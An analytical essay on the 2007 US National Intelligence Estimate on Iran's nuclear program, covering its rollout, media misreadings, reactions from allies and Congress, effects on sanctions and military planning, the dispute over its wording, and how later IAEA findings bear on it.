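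The estimate's quick release was part of the trouble. Bush heard the findings on a Wednesday, and the public read them the following Monday. Treverton concludes that this speed wrecked any plan to present them carefully.

### What officials stressed and what reporters asked

McConnell was away on a long-planned trip on December 3, so Kerr briefed the press that afternoon. Fingar, Van Diepen and Hayden went with him. Fingar had expected the briefing to focus on how much more confident the agencies had become that Iran had run a secret weapons program and lied about it to inspectors, the UN Security Council and European negotiators. The briefing was also supposed to make clear that the halt had not changed the date by which Iran could have enough uranium for a bomb.

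Hadley followed at 3:35. He warned reporters that the key judgments were "a little difficult to sort through" and said his opening statement would take 15 to 20 minutes. He called the estimate good news on balance and said the administration had been right to worry about a secret program, which international pressure had helped to stop. But he added that Iran was still enriching uranium and testing missiles, and that weapons-grade material was "the long pole in the tent", the hardest part of making a bomb. Later he read out most of the footnote that defined "nuclear weapons program".

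Hadley was first asked whether it was troubling that the United States had been so wrong. He denied that it had been, arguing that Iran did have a weapons program and the agencies had therefore been right to be concerned. This answer was weak because the 2005 judgment was about Iran's aims at the time, not its past work.

Reporters then asked about Bush, who had said on October 17 that anyone interested in avoiding World War III ought to want to keep Iran from learning how to make a nuclear weapon. They asked why the remark was not hype, what he had known when he made it, and when Cheney had found out. They also asked whether other countries would now relax, whether Russia and China would have a better case against sanctions, and whether the affair would remind people of Iraq. Enrichment came up mainly in Hadley's answers.

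Most of the questions were good ones and cannot be blamed on the first clause. The government had reversed itself on a matter over which its leaders had recently mentioned a world war, so even a reporter who had studied every footnote would have asked when the president knew. Different wording could have made the estimate easier to explain, but the reversal would have been just as newsworthy.

When Bush took questions from the press the next morning, the first questioner asked about a report that Iran had halted its weapons program and that the program "remains frozen". The agencies had only moderate confidence that it was still frozen as of mid-2007 and had not judged the months since. The second questioner said that Iran had halted its "nuclear program", leaving out "weapons". Bush said, "We know the program is halted," which was firmer than anything the agencies had written about the present.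 Moments later he called for pressure on Iran to "suspend its program", this time using "program" to mean enrichment rather than the halted weapons work.

Another reporter told him that the rest of the world would see the halt as the lead of the story. Bush answered, "Right."

### The first headlines

The Los Angeles Times ran its story under the headline *Iran's nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude*, although the agencies had said they were unsure about Iran's ambitions. The article itself was much better. In the second paragraph, the reporters warned that Iran could resume weapons work at any point, and further down they covered the centrifuges at Natanz and the dates by which Iran might produce enough uranium for a weapon.

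Mother Jones' *New Iran NIE Shocker* carried the longer headline "Nuke Weapons Program Shut Down in 2003". The writer joked that any journalist would have advised the intelligence director to put a similar headline on the report itself. The post quoted long passages of the key judgments but twice dropped the word "weapons", so that Iran had "halted its nuclear program". Anyone who relied on it would have thought that the centrifuges had stopped. A day later, HeraldNet's *Bush says Iran a danger* (2007) stated in its headline that the regime had abandoned its "nuke program", although the agencies had written that Iran was at least keeping its options open.

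Specialists also made mistakes in reporting the estimate. In a statement published by the IAEA (2007), its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, welcomed the American conclusion that there had been "no on-going nuclear weapons program" in Iran since the fall of 2003, but left out the U.S. agencies' reservations about how long the halt had lasted and how much it covered. Iran Watch, a site that tracks Iran's weapons programs, wrote in *U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran Concludes that Iran's Nuclear Weapon Effort* (2007) that Iran probably could not make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb before 2015, although the agencies' range began in 2010.

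Nearly all of these errors made Iran look less dangerous than the agencies had described it, though the examples don't show how most of the press handled the story. According to Ynet, Kerr complained in 2008 that the agencies' serious concerns about Iran's intentions had dropped out of the public debate, even though officials had spent months trying to draw attention to them.

### Allies and Iran

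Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory" for his country. But on December 9, according to Iran Watch, a Foreign Ministry spokesman denied that Iran had had a weapons program before 2003, contradicting the estimate's judgment that Iran had halted one that year.

Israeli leaders publicly disputed the estimate. A spokesman for Prime Minister Ehud Olmert said that only weapons could logically explain Iran's investment in its nuclear program. Defense Minister Ehud Barak allowed that Iran might have stopped its weapons work in 2003 but said Israel believed it had since resumed. The real disagreement was over whether Iran had restarted, and the American agencies were less sure about that than about the halt.

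European governments reacted calmly. The French Foreign Ministry said its position had not changed. In Iran Watch's *Briefing From the Prime Minister's Spokesperson on the U.S. National Intelligence Estimate* (2007), the British government's spokesman said the estimate confirmed that Britain had been right to worry and showed that sanctions and pressure had had some effect. This was Hadley's argument in nearly the same words, so officials, at least in London, had accepted the message the White House wanted to send.

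Bush spent part of January 2008 repairing relations in the Middle East. At a press conference with Olmert on January 9, he said that the estimate had "sent the signal to some" that the United States might not consider an Iranian bomb a serious problem (Iran Watch, *Joint Press Conference with Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert*, 2008). He seems to have gone further in private. *Bush's Empire* (emptywheel, 2008) quotes a report by the journalist Michael Hirsh, in which an unnamed senior official said that Bush had "all but disowned the document" to Olmert and told the Israelis that he could not control what the agencies said. Asked about these meetings, Hadley said that Bush had said the same things in private as in public (Iran Watch, *Press Briefing by Stephen Hadley on Israeli-Palestinian Peace Process*, 2008).

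Bush's memoir makes Hirsh's report more believable. According to the Iran Times's summary of the book, Bush began a meeting with King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia by saying he was sure everyone there thought he had written the estimate himself to avoid acting against Iran. He said the agencies worked independently and added, "I am as angry about it as you are." On December 4 he had called the same work "a great discovery" and praised it as a product of his intelligence reforms.

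As Bush understood them, his Saudi hosts took publication as a deliberate signal that the United States did not intend to fight. Governments that control their own intelligence services might well assume that an American president controls his. A better definition of "program" than the one in the estimate's footnote would not have removed that suspicion. Bush is the only source for this account, however, and he was reporting what he believed the Saudis thought before they had spoken.

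### Washington

Democrats welcomed the estimate as a rebuke to the administration. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in *Chairman Rockefeller Statement on Iran NIE Key Judgments* (2007) that the agencies had learned from Iraq and had broken with the views of senior officials. Representative John Tierney, in a statement from the National Security Subcommittee (2007), attacked the administration's "overheated rhetoric" and said that there was time to deal with Iran and that there were ways to do it without force. Fingar had wanted policymakers to draw a similar conclusion from the estimate.

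Some Republicans doubted the analysis. Within days Kerr issued an unusual written defense, expressing confidence in the agencies' methods (Space War, *US intelligence official defends report on Iran*).

The argument put intelligence gathering at risk, because officials who wanted to show why the agencies had changed their minds began to describe the evidence to journalists. A former official told the Los Angeles Times about an intercepted call in which a senior Iranian complained that the program had been suspended. According to Government Executive, officials also told interviewers about a stolen journal and a captured laptop with nuclear designs. McConnell said that declassification could make spying on Iran much harder. Weapons experts worried that the agencies might lose the sources they would need to notice if Iran restarted the program.

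### Sanctions

The Security Council had imposed two rounds of sanctions before the estimate appeared. Resolution 1737, adopted in December 2006, banned supplies for enrichment and froze the assets of people and companies involved in Iran's nuclear and missile programs. Resolution 1747, adopted in March 2007, banned Iranian arms exports and froze more assets. Both votes were unanimous. The United States and its partners were working on a third round when the agencies published their findings.

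On the day the estimate was published, a Democratic Senate staffer told Mother Jones that it could set back the third round of sanctions. He thought a setback might even help Cheney, who could then argue that diplomacy had failed and only military pressure remained. At his briefing, Hadley predicted that some countries would use the estimate as "an excuse or a pretext" for doing less. He argued that they should do more, since the agencies believed that pressure had produced the halt.

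In his memoir, Bush wrote that momentum for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. He quoted the journalist David Sanger's observation that the estimate had relieved the same pressure that, by its own account, had led Iran to stop its nuclear weapons program.

The council nevertheless adopted a third round of sanctions, Resolution 1803, on March 3, 2008, three months after the estimate's release. Fourteen members voted for it and Indonesia abstained. The council banned travel by several people connected with the nuclear program, froze further assets and tightened controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. In softer terms, it called on governments to be vigilant about dealings with Iranian banks, especially Bank Melli and Bank Saderat, and to inspect suspicious cargo on Iran's state airline and shipping line.

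The dates help in judging Bush's claim. Three months passed between the first two rounds of sanctions, and more than eleven between the second and the third. The agencies published the estimate more than eight months into that longer gap, so most of the delay had another cause.

McGovern (2010), in *Iran-Nuke NIE Stopped Bush on War*, quotes President Vladimir Putin telling his French counterpart, Nicolas Sarkozy, in early October 2007 that Russia had no information showing that Iran was trying to produce nuclear weapons and assumed that Iran had no such plans. Two months later, the American estimate gave him support for this position. Bush telephoned Putin about the estimate on December 4, as MPR News' *President Bush* (2007) reported. At his press conference that day, Bush said that commercial competition was also an obstacle, because companies feared losing market share to competitors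 from other countries if they left Iran.

The estimate probably did weaken the third round. It gave reluctant governments an American document to quote and made the matter seem less urgent to others. It seems less likely that the council would have agreed on something much tougher without it. The effect also faded fairly quickly. In March 2008 the Israeli analyst Kam (2008) judged in *The Devaluation of the National Intelligence Estimate of the Iranian Threat* that the estimate had at first seemed to limit pressure on Iran, but that those limits had already loosened because of criticism of the document and assurances from the American and other governments that their policies had not changed.

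### The military option

Bush insisted on December 4 that nothing had changed and that the best diplomacy kept "all options" on the table. But in his memoir he wrote that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side". He asked how he could explain an attack on the nuclear facilities of a country that his own intelligence agencies said had "no active nuclear weapons program".

The obvious targets of a strike on Iran included enrichment plants like Natanz. The agencies had expressly excluded these plants from their definition of the weapons program in a footnote, but Hadley had spent his briefing explaining why they were the main problem. Bush therefore still had an argument for a strike, but he thought he could no longer make it in public. He was very likely right, because he had already gone to war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist, and his case against Iran would have depended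 on the footnote.

Bush's memoir gives some indication of how close the United States was to attacking Iran before December 2007. Ynet's *Bush admits considered attack on Iran* quotes the memoir on his order to the Pentagon to study what a strike would require. The aim was to stop Iran's progress toward a bomb "at least temporarily". He called force his last resort, and his advisers were split on the idea, according to RFE/RL's account of the book. He complained about press reports that he was plotting a war, and wrote that he had been trying to hold a coalition together to avoid one.

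Other participants thought the supporters of diplomacy were already ahead. John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations who wanted a harder policy, told the Los Angeles Times on the day of the release that the administration had no real debate left, because Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Secretary of Defense Robert Gates had "fundamentally won". In Kabul the next day, Gates said the estimate had "validated the administration's strategy" of diplomatic and economic pressure, MPR News reported. In 2009 Cheney described himself as "probably a bigger advocate of military action than any of my colleagues".

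McGovern, a former CIA analyst who strongly opposed war with Iran, argues that the estimate prevented one. The best evidence for this is Bush's statement that his hands were tied, which McGovern cites. But McGovern also thinks Bush might have revived the plan for war if senior officers had not warned him of the chaos that would follow. He names Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Admiral William Fallon, who commanded US forces in the Middle East. McGovern infers what they told Bush and does not quote either man's conversations with him. If he is right about them, the estimate was one of several obstacles to war.

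Bush's testimony also needs some caution. He was writing after he left office, when allies who had wanted a strike could ask why he never ordered one, and citing the estimate let him put the responsibility on the intelligence agencies. His claim that the estimate tied his hands is also hard to reconcile with his claim that he was trying to avoid a war. Both can be partly true if he wanted the threat of force mainly as leverage over Iran. In that case the estimate deprived him of a credible threat, which would have mattered to his diplomacy even if he had never intended to carry it out.

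### Publication or a leak

Some of these effects would probably have followed even if Bush had kept the key judgments secret. Members of Congress were going to read that Iran had halted its weapons program, and Bush and Cheney both expected the finding to reach the press. Treverton thinks Cheney was probably right, and that secrecy would then have made it harder for officials to explain what the agencies meant. The press could easily have reported a leaked first clause without the footnote or the judgments about enrichment, and Hadley could not have read the footnote to reporters.

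A leak would have carried less weight than publication. Foreign governments could not have quoted it as the official view of the United States, and the White House could have declined to confirm it. The published estimate stated, in the agencies' own words and with the authority of all sixteen, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program. A table on the last page showed that the agencies had changed their minds. This was more useful than an anonymous newspaper quotation to a government looking for a reason to resist sanctions.

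## The dispute over the wording

Hardly anyone who publicly attacked the Iran estimate had read it. The critics had only a three-page summary without the supporting evidence, so they argued mostly about how the agencies had worded their findings, and why. Fingar still objected to this in 2013, when he complained in The American Interest's *It's Complicated* that the first critics could have seen only the summary and that they attacked people, including him, rather than the substance. His complaint is fair about some of them, but readers can judge whether a published sentence is clear without seeing secret evidence. Within a few months of the estimate's release, the director of national intelligence told the Senate that he should have made the wording clearer.

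### A definition in a footnote

Other critics often quoted James Schlesinger, who had run the CIA, the Defense Department and the Energy Department. In *Stupid Intelligence on Iran*, Schlesinger (2007) wrote that the agencies had overstated their key judgments. In an excerpt carried by the news digest Daily Alert, he objected mainly to the definition of "nuclear weapons program", which he said was "hidden in a footnote". He argued that by leaving out declared enrichment, the agencies had excluded the activity that alarmed other governments.

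Declared enrichment was also what the Security Council's sanctions were meant to stop, so a reader who gave "nuclear weapons program" its everyday meaning would think Iran had given up enrichment.

Valerie Lincy and Gary Milhollin, who tracked Iran's weapons work professionally, called the estimate's definition of a nuclear weapons program "ludicrously narrow" in *In Iran We Trust?* (The New York Times, 2007). They wrote that the roughly 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz could make enough uranium for one bomb in about a year if they ran continuously, and that Iran had no plausible civilian use for them because Russia had contracted to supply its reactor fuel. They thought Iran had stopped only the work that would reveal a weapons effort if discovered, and had continued whatever it could describe as civilian.

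*The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (Phillips 2008), a list of criticisms written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, went further and suggested that Iran might have stopped weaponization because it already had a workable design. Bomb designs date from the 1940s, and American scientists were so sure the Hiroshima bomb would work that they didn't test it before using it. The smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had also given Iran instructions for machining uranium into the hemispheres of a bomb's core. The agencies published nothing about how far the design work had got, so a reader of the key judgments can't rule out Phillips's explanation.

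In *Misreading the Iran Report*, published in The Washington Post, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger pointed out that the agencies qualified the term "nuclear weapons program" once and then kept using it without the qualification. The term appears seven times in the eight judgments, and only the first use has the footnote. Someone who started reading at judgment E would have seen no sign that it had a special meaning.

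The defense is that the distinction was real and the agencies drew it openly. Fingar said in 2013 that they had never written or implied that Iran's whole program had stopped. The text supports him, since Judgments C and D both state that Iran was still enriching uranium. Some critics overlooked these judgments. Phillips wrote that the key judgments did not discuss Iran's return to enrichment, although the agencies had given the month it resumed.

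The agencies were right to distinguish Iran's secret nuclear work from its declared work, but they chose a bad label when they used the familiar term "nuclear weapons program" for the secret work alone. A writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared this to saying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction because someone had found a few degraded mustard gas shells in the desert. That claim is true under some definition, but the dispute had been about something else.

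### The first sentence

Bolton objected to the order of the estimate's findings. Three days after the release, he wrote in the Washington Post that the agencies had put their headline finding "in a way that guarantees the totality of the conclusions will be misread", according to an excerpt in Daily Alert. In the Wall Street Journal in February 2008, as quoted by Treverton, he asked whether McConnell believed that the first sentence was "the NIE's single most important point" and, if not, why it came first.

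Treverton calls this criticism "overheated but not wrong". The board would answer that the halt was the new finding. Bolton himself thought there was little real difference between the 2005 and 2007 estimates. If little else had changed, the case for opening with the halt was stronger, at least for readers who remembered the 2005 estimate.

But a new finding is not necessarily an important one, as Greg Thielmann inadvertently showed when he defended the estimate in the Arms Control Association's *The Iran Nuclear NIE of 2007* (2010). He listed its main conclusions in his own order, with enrichment first and the halt second, and moved the definition from the footnote into the sentence. These changes met two of the main objections to the estimate.

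Treverton's own criticism is that the key judgments never said that the supply of fissile material, not the design of the weapon, would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb. Without that fact, the halt seems to have delayed the bomb. Suppose Iran needed until 2012 to make the uranium and one year to build the device. It could then leave the device alone until 2011 without delaying the bomb. A reader who did not know this had no reason to see that the dates for uranium were the ones that mattered.

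Kissinger knew this, and gathered that the estimate treated fissile material as the main limit, but he still complained that it didn't estimate how long a warhead would take. Fingar had meant to make the point about uranium at the press briefing on December 3, and Hadley made it that afternoon, but neither could add it to the text.

The best reply to Treverton is that the agencies wrote for officials who worked on Iran and already knew that enrichment was the slow part of building a bomb. Yet the estimate gave those same officials a full page explaining what words such as "probably" meant. It was also going to Congress, which had ordered it, and Treverton finds it hard to believe that the drafters did not foresee how people there would react to the first clause.

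Fingar's recollections support Treverton. In a passage quoted in the case study, Fingar mentions worries that the judgment would leak and that people would distort it if they did not see it in the context of the other judgments. The agencies put some context beside it, in the clause about Iran keeping its options open. But that clause is about Iran's intentions, and most readers lacked the information about uranium.

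Critics also faulted the estimate for leaving out missiles. Phillips argued that Iran's long-range missiles were too inaccurate to be worth the money without nuclear warheads. The NIC's scope note listed five questions about Iran's intentions, the influences on its decisions and its ability to develop nuclear weapons, but none about delivery. Drafters can choose which subjects to cover, so this omission is easier to defend than the missing sentence on fissile material, which readers needed to understand a subject the estimate did cover.

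### What "pressure" meant

The agencies had high confidence that Iran stopped mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after its secret work was exposed. Kissinger offered an explanation he considered more plausible. In 2003 the United States had troops in Afghanistan and was invading Iraq, both neighbors of Iran, and it justified the Iraq war by the need to remove weapons of mass destruction. Iran's leaders could have decided that they had to hold back. By the fall of 2005 the Americans were struggling in Iraq, and Iran's leaders could have felt safe to resume building a nuclear capability, this time under a civilian label, and leave the warhead until they had enough material.

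Bolton, who was the State Department's under secretary for arms control in 2003, denied that there had been any significant diplomatic pressure on Iran that year. The emptywheel post *John Bolton Time Warp* (2007) replied that Bolton was ignoring the contacts Iran had attempted, and quoted a former official who recalled a detailed proposal from the Iranian Foreign Ministry in the spring of 2003. The proposal is evidence that Iran wanted to talk, but US troops took Baghdad that same spring, so it is poor evidence that diplomacy was the reason.

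The timing of the halt doesn't show which theory is right. Kissinger placed it in February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, while the agencies placed it in the fall. The later date fits Kissinger's theory better than February does, because Saddam Hussein had fallen by then. But it also fits the agencies' theory, because in September the IAEA had given Iran until the end of October to correct its breaches of the inspection rules.

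Another critic thought the estimate already contained Kissinger's explanation. *Policy Disruption by NIE* (2008), an essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, said that "international pressure" could only mean the American campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq. Fingar took the phrase to mean diplomacy, and wrote in 2013 that the critics disliked "the implication that diplomacy had been effective". The agencies had said the pressure resulted from the exposure of Iran's nuclear work, which suggests inspectors and sanctions, but they never used the word "diplomatic", and a threat of attack is also pressure. The vagueness was unfortunate because a president who believes that the invasion of Iraq frightened Iran will draw a different lesson from one who believes that inspectors did.

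Treverton distinguishes between puzzles, which a good enough source can solve, and mysteries, which no single source can. Whether Iran was still working on a warhead in 2004 is a puzzle. Why its leaders stopped, and what might influence them next time, are mysteries. The agencies had new evidence about the puzzle and also drew conclusions about the mysteries. The high confidence about Iran's motive is the hardest part of the first judgment to justify from the published pages.

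Two other critics, John McCreary and Richard Posner, questioned the same inference. If fear of American power caused the halt, they asked, what would Iran do in 2008, with US forces tied down in two wars and a president near the end of his term? They also asked how long the agencies would take to notice a restart, given that they had taken four years to notice the halt.

Kissinger also objected to the agencies' suggestion that some mixture of threats and opportunities might persuade Iran to extend the halt, which he called "a policy, not an intelligence, judgment". This is his weakest point. On a page published with the key judgments, the NIC explained that NIEs are supposed to identify implications for US policy, and the suggestion about Iran was heavily hedged.

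### The charge of politicization

Some critics thought the wording was deliberate. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay described a "relentless guerrilla campaign" by intelligence analysts against the president's policies. It named three former State Department officials: Fingar, Van Diepen and Kenneth Brill, who directed the National Counterproliferation Center. Pielke (2007), in *Chutzpah*, quoted Bolton telling the magazine Der Spiegel that the estimate was "politics disguised as intelligence". Pielke thought it took chutzpah for a former member of the Bush administration to say this.

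Critics repeated the charge for years. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, called the estimate "deceptive" in 2010. In 2015, Bill Gertz, a columnist for The Washington Times, cited unnamed officials who believed that senior people at the agencies had wanted to talk the administration out of a war.

Fingar wrote in The American Interest that preventing the use of force "was never an objective or even a consideration", though he was glad if the estimate did prevent a war. Because he was the one accused, the circumstances are better evidence than his denial, and most of them support him.

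The same officials had brought a draft with the opposite conclusion almost to final approval in June 2007, which they would hardly have done if they were determined to clear Iran. The Foreign Policy Research Institute described Van Diepen as especially resistant to sanctions, but the estimate produced under him credits pressure with stopping the weapons program and proposes more of it, which makes him an unlikely culprit. Hayden, the CIA director, told Treverton that Douglas Feith, a former under secretary of defense, and several others had attacked him and blamed Van Diepen and Fingar. Hayden had questioned both men at length himself, and he stood by them.

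The critics were also wrong about who decided on the release. The president had ordered it over the agencies' objections, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute treated it as another unauthorized disclosure by officials who wanted to make policy. Kissinger made a milder version of the same mistake. He worried that intelligence officers were becoming advocates, and cited an official's explanation that "we felt it was important to release this information". He had reason to think the agencies had chosen the release, since they had publicly accepted responsibility for it despite having opposed it.

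Fingar cites an anonymous survey of about 20,000 analysts, which his office conducted every year to find out whether they knew of attempts to make analysts change their judgments for political reasons. It typically found fewer than a dozen cases, and no attempt had succeeded. This doesn't help him, because the survey covered pressure on analysts, while the accusation was that the authors had followed their own convictions. He is more persuasive when he argues that anyone who wanted to slant an estimate would have had to fool or recruit analysts in several departments, who answered to different cabinet secretaries.

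In a passage quoted by Treverton, Bush wondered whether the agencies had tried so hard to avoid repeating their mistake on Iraq that they underestimated the threat from Iran. Schlesinger similarly suspected that analysts had gone back to an older habit of refusing to go beyond the "hard evidence". Neither explanation requires bad faith, and both are harder to dismiss than a plot. Fingar admits that the failure on Iraq affected how he and his colleagues handled Iran, although he means that it made them more careful. Overcorrection would also leave few traces, since the analysts would sincerely think they were being rigorous. Testing for it means comparing the judgment with later evidence about Iran, not examining the wording.

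The participants have continued to defend their work. Jervis and Wirtz (2022) collected essays by Fingar, Van Diepen, the former CIA official McLaughlin and others in *The 2007 Iran Nuclear Estimate Revisited*. Wirtz's introduction is called "How could getting it right go so wrong?" In *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, Fingar concludes from the attacks on him and his colleagues that agencies should protect the names of the analysts who write estimates.

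### What McConnell and Hayden conceded

McConnell, one of the officials in charge of the estimate, told the Senate early in 2008 that he would word it differently if he could do it again, the Washington Times (2008) reported. He told one panel that he would be "very specific" about "what was canceled and what continued". He told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he would have made this clear in the key judgments if he had known that he would have to publish them. "I'll take responsibility," he said, and called it an error in judgment. But he told the Armed Services Committee that the press had mischaracterized the estimate.

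McConnell's excuse was that he had not foreseen publication. That is reasonable for a text that assumed expert readers, but it doesn't explain why the first sentence left out Iran's declared enrichment. The enrichment was not secret, and the agencies could just as easily have mentioned it there in a classified document without making the document less useful to cleared officials.

On March 11, Hayden told the newspaper's editors and reporters that a weapons program has three elements (fissile material, weaponization and delivery systems) and that the agencies had claimed a halt only in weaponization. He said much of the coverage had reported this as "Iran stops nuclear program". On NBC's *Meet the Press* at the end of the month, he asked why Iran would accept such international consequences if it did not at least want to keep the option of a weapon. He added that Iran might already have decided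 to build one.

Phillips accused both men of "backpedaling", which is too strong for what they said about the halt. Neither withdrew that finding, but both now led with enrichment and missiles. Hayden did go further than the published judgments when he speculated that Iran might already have decided on a weapon, since the agencies had written that they did not know Iran's intentions. Aftergood, of the Federation of American Scientists, told the newspaper that he preferred mixed signals to "a blank wall of secrecy".

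The two directors, though, got the estimate slightly wrong when they explained it. Hayden said that only weaponization had stopped, and the newspaper reported that McConnell said much the same about the design of the bomb. The footnote also covers secret enrichment and conversion, which the agencies thought had probably stopped too. Hayden gave the full version in 2015, when he told Gertz that the estimate put the matter "rather inartfully". If the head of the CIA left out half of the definition in conversation, reporters on a deadline were unlikely to get it right.

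A shorter definition was available. The publisher's summary of *The 2007 Iran Nuclear Estimate Revisited* describes the finding as being that Iran "had probably suspended its clandestine effort to develop a nuclear weapon". The word "clandestine" does most of the footnote's work, and "suspended" is less final than "halted". ("Probably" is the publisher's addition.)

### Who was responsible for the misreading

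The writer at the Cato Institute blamed the press. On the day of the release, he landed in Los Angeles to give a talk on Iran. The document wouldn't open properly on his BlackBerry, but he found the first sentence and the footnote, and that night he told his audience that the reporting was "at least mildly misleading". He argued that journalists had three pages to read and a list of experts to call, so those who missed the footnote were lazy or stupid.

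This fits the reports that dropped the word "weapons" and so described Iran as having halted its whole nuclear program. It fits less well with his own example of a bad headline, "NIE: Iran halted nuclear weapons program in 2003", which repeats the estimate's first clause almost word for word. The newspaper did not invent that claim, and a headline has no room for a footnote. Besides, the writer was a foreign policy analyst on his way to lecture about Iran, and knew what to look for.

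Some of the press did see the point. The USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2007), a digest compiled two days after the release, lists an article called "The Thin Line Between Civilian And Military Nuclear Programs" among the week's coverage. By December 6, Bolton, Lincy and Milhollin had all attacked the definition in major newspapers. Anyone who followed the story for three days could have learned that Iran was still enriching uranium.

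The estimate's wording, unlike careless journalism, explains why even people with no reason to be careless misread it. ElBaradei, who ran the agency that inspected Natanz, left out the reservations. Bush said that the program was halted, though this hurt his own policy. The estimate's critics misread it in the opposite direction. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay said that Iran could "likely" produce enough uranium for a warhead by 2009, a date the agencies had called very unlikely. Kissinger wrote that Iran might do so by the end of 2009 and make more warheads between 2010 and 2015, but the agencies had given that later range for the first weapon's worth of uranium. Because both sides misread the estimate in the direction they already leaned, its wording probably made it easy to misread.

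In the lecture quoted by Arms Control Wonk, Fingar said that it "continues to mystify me" how anyone could think the agencies had dismissed Iran's nuclear activities as a problem. He knew what "program" meant in the document, and after a year of work on it he could probably no longer read the sentence as a new reader would. The reforms after Iraq had taught the agencies to show how sure they were, and Squassoni thought the key judgments unusually clear and specific about confidence levels. But stating confidence levels did not prevent this confusion, which was over what "program" referred to.

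Still, the wording doesn't fully explain the reaction to the estimate. The sentence "We do not know whether it currently intends to develop nuclear weapons" is plain and has no footnote, yet many readers ignored it. Some of the damage to the administration also required no misreading. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran report undercuts Bush* (2007) opened with the president's warning about World War III, and that story did not depend on the definition of "program".

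The third explanation is that people read the estimate in the way that suited them. Thielmann blamed "pundits with an axe to grind", whose misinterpretations he called careless or deliberate. Governments also had reasons to read it their own way. China's ambassador to the United Nations said within days that everyone now started "from the presumption that now things have changed". But a New York Times article of November 30, reprinted in the Air Force digest, shows that the diplomacy was already so weak that the estimate could do it little harm. Officials from the six countries negotiating over Iran were saying that their efforts had run out of momentum and that any new resolution would be weak. China had just failed to send anyone to a key meeting.

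Political interest explains why the misreading spread and why corrections made so little difference. Hadley corrected it at length within hours and was largely ignored. But political interest doesn't explain why people picked this sentence, or why Bush overstated it against his own interest. Someone looking for support in a political argument needs a sentence that works when quoted alone, and the agencies had put one in the most prominent place in the document.

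The board had approved the wording before Bush decided to publish, so the very late decision to declassify can't have caused the overstatement, as Schlesinger suspected it had. But because the decision came so late, nobody read the text as the public would until it was too late to change. McConnell accepted the blame for that. The White House also deserves some of the blame, for letting the three pages go out without a covering note about enrichment.

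## Whether the judgment held up, and its use up to 2026

Most of the 2007 judgment holds up well against what US agencies and international inspectors learned afterward. As late as March 2025, the head of US intelligence told Congress that Iran had suspended a nuclear weapons program in 2003. Three months later, President Donald Trump said that she was wrong, and American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment plants, though the bombing doesn't settle whether the agencies were right about 2003.

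### What the intelligence chiefs repeated

Ronald Burgess, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the Voice of America in January 2010 that the estimate's "bottom line assessments" still held true. He had seen no sign that Iran's government had decided to go ahead with a nuclear weapons program, but added that "we don't know what we don't know". James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in 2011 that Iran was keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons, and that the agencies did not know whether it would eventually decide to do so. He repeated this almost word for word in January 2012. Treverton, who quotes these remarks in his case study, found that nobody had retracted the 2007 finding and that newer information tended to confirm it.

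The same agencies made all of these statements, partly from the same evidence. The statements therefore show that the analysts had not changed their minds, but do not establish that they were right.

Clapper also changed the order used in the 2007 estimate. His sentence began by saying that Iran was keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons, which the 2007 estimate had put second, and added that it was doing so partly by developing capabilities that would make weapons easier to produce. Someone who remembered only that sentence would have known that the worrying work was continuing. Even so, *Top 4 threats against America* in The Christian Science Monitor listed Iran under the heading "good news", because Clapper had said that it had not decided to build a weapon.

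### What the inspectors found

The IAEA could question Iran directly and visit some of the places involved. In an annex to a report on Iran, the IAEA (2011) described information that Iran had worked on a nuclear explosive device under a "structured programme" before the end of 2003. It also had indications that some of this work had continued after 2003, and that some "may still be ongoing". The information came from ten member states, a foreign scientist who had worked on the program, and other sources. A reporter for the news agency IPS (2011) judged the evidence substantial for the years before 2003 but "shaky" on how much work had continued.

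Four years later the inspectors could be more definite. Under a July 2015 agreement, Iran answered written questions, met IAEA experts and let the agency's head visit a disputed location at the Parchin military site. The agency's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) contains the results.

According to the information the inspectors had gathered, the work began in the late 1980s at a body called the Physics Research Centre. By the early 2000s it was concentrated in the AMAD Plan, led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, which Iran stopped in late 2003. Staff recorded their work in full, and cleaned or got rid of equipment and workplaces to leave little evidence of it. Fakhrizadeh later set up a new organization, known by its Persian initials as SPND.

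The inspectors concluded that some relevant activities took place after 2003 but were not part of a coordinated effort. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, told its board that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, wrote that these findings corroborated the 2007 estimate. The findings support some parts of the estimate better than others.

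| What the agencies wrote in 2007 | What the IAEA found by 2015 | How the judgment fares |
|---|---|---|
| Military bodies worked on nuclear weapons until fall 2003 (high confidence) | A coordinated effort before the end of 2003, which did not get beyond studies and some skills | Supported, though the work was less advanced than "program" may suggest |
| Iran halted the program in fall 2003 (high confidence) | The AMAD Plan stopped in late 2003 | Supported |
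| The halt covered the entire program (only moderate confidence for the NIC and the Energy Department) | Some activities continued after 2003 | Strained |
| Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007 (moderate confidence) | No coordinated effort after 2003, but some activity | Supported if "program" means an organized effort |
| Covert conversion and enrichment probably stopped in 2003 | No sign of undeclared fuel production beyond what Iran later declared | Mostly supported |
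| Iran was at least keeping its options open (moderate-to-high confidence) | Staff preserved a full record, and their leader founded a new organization | Supported |

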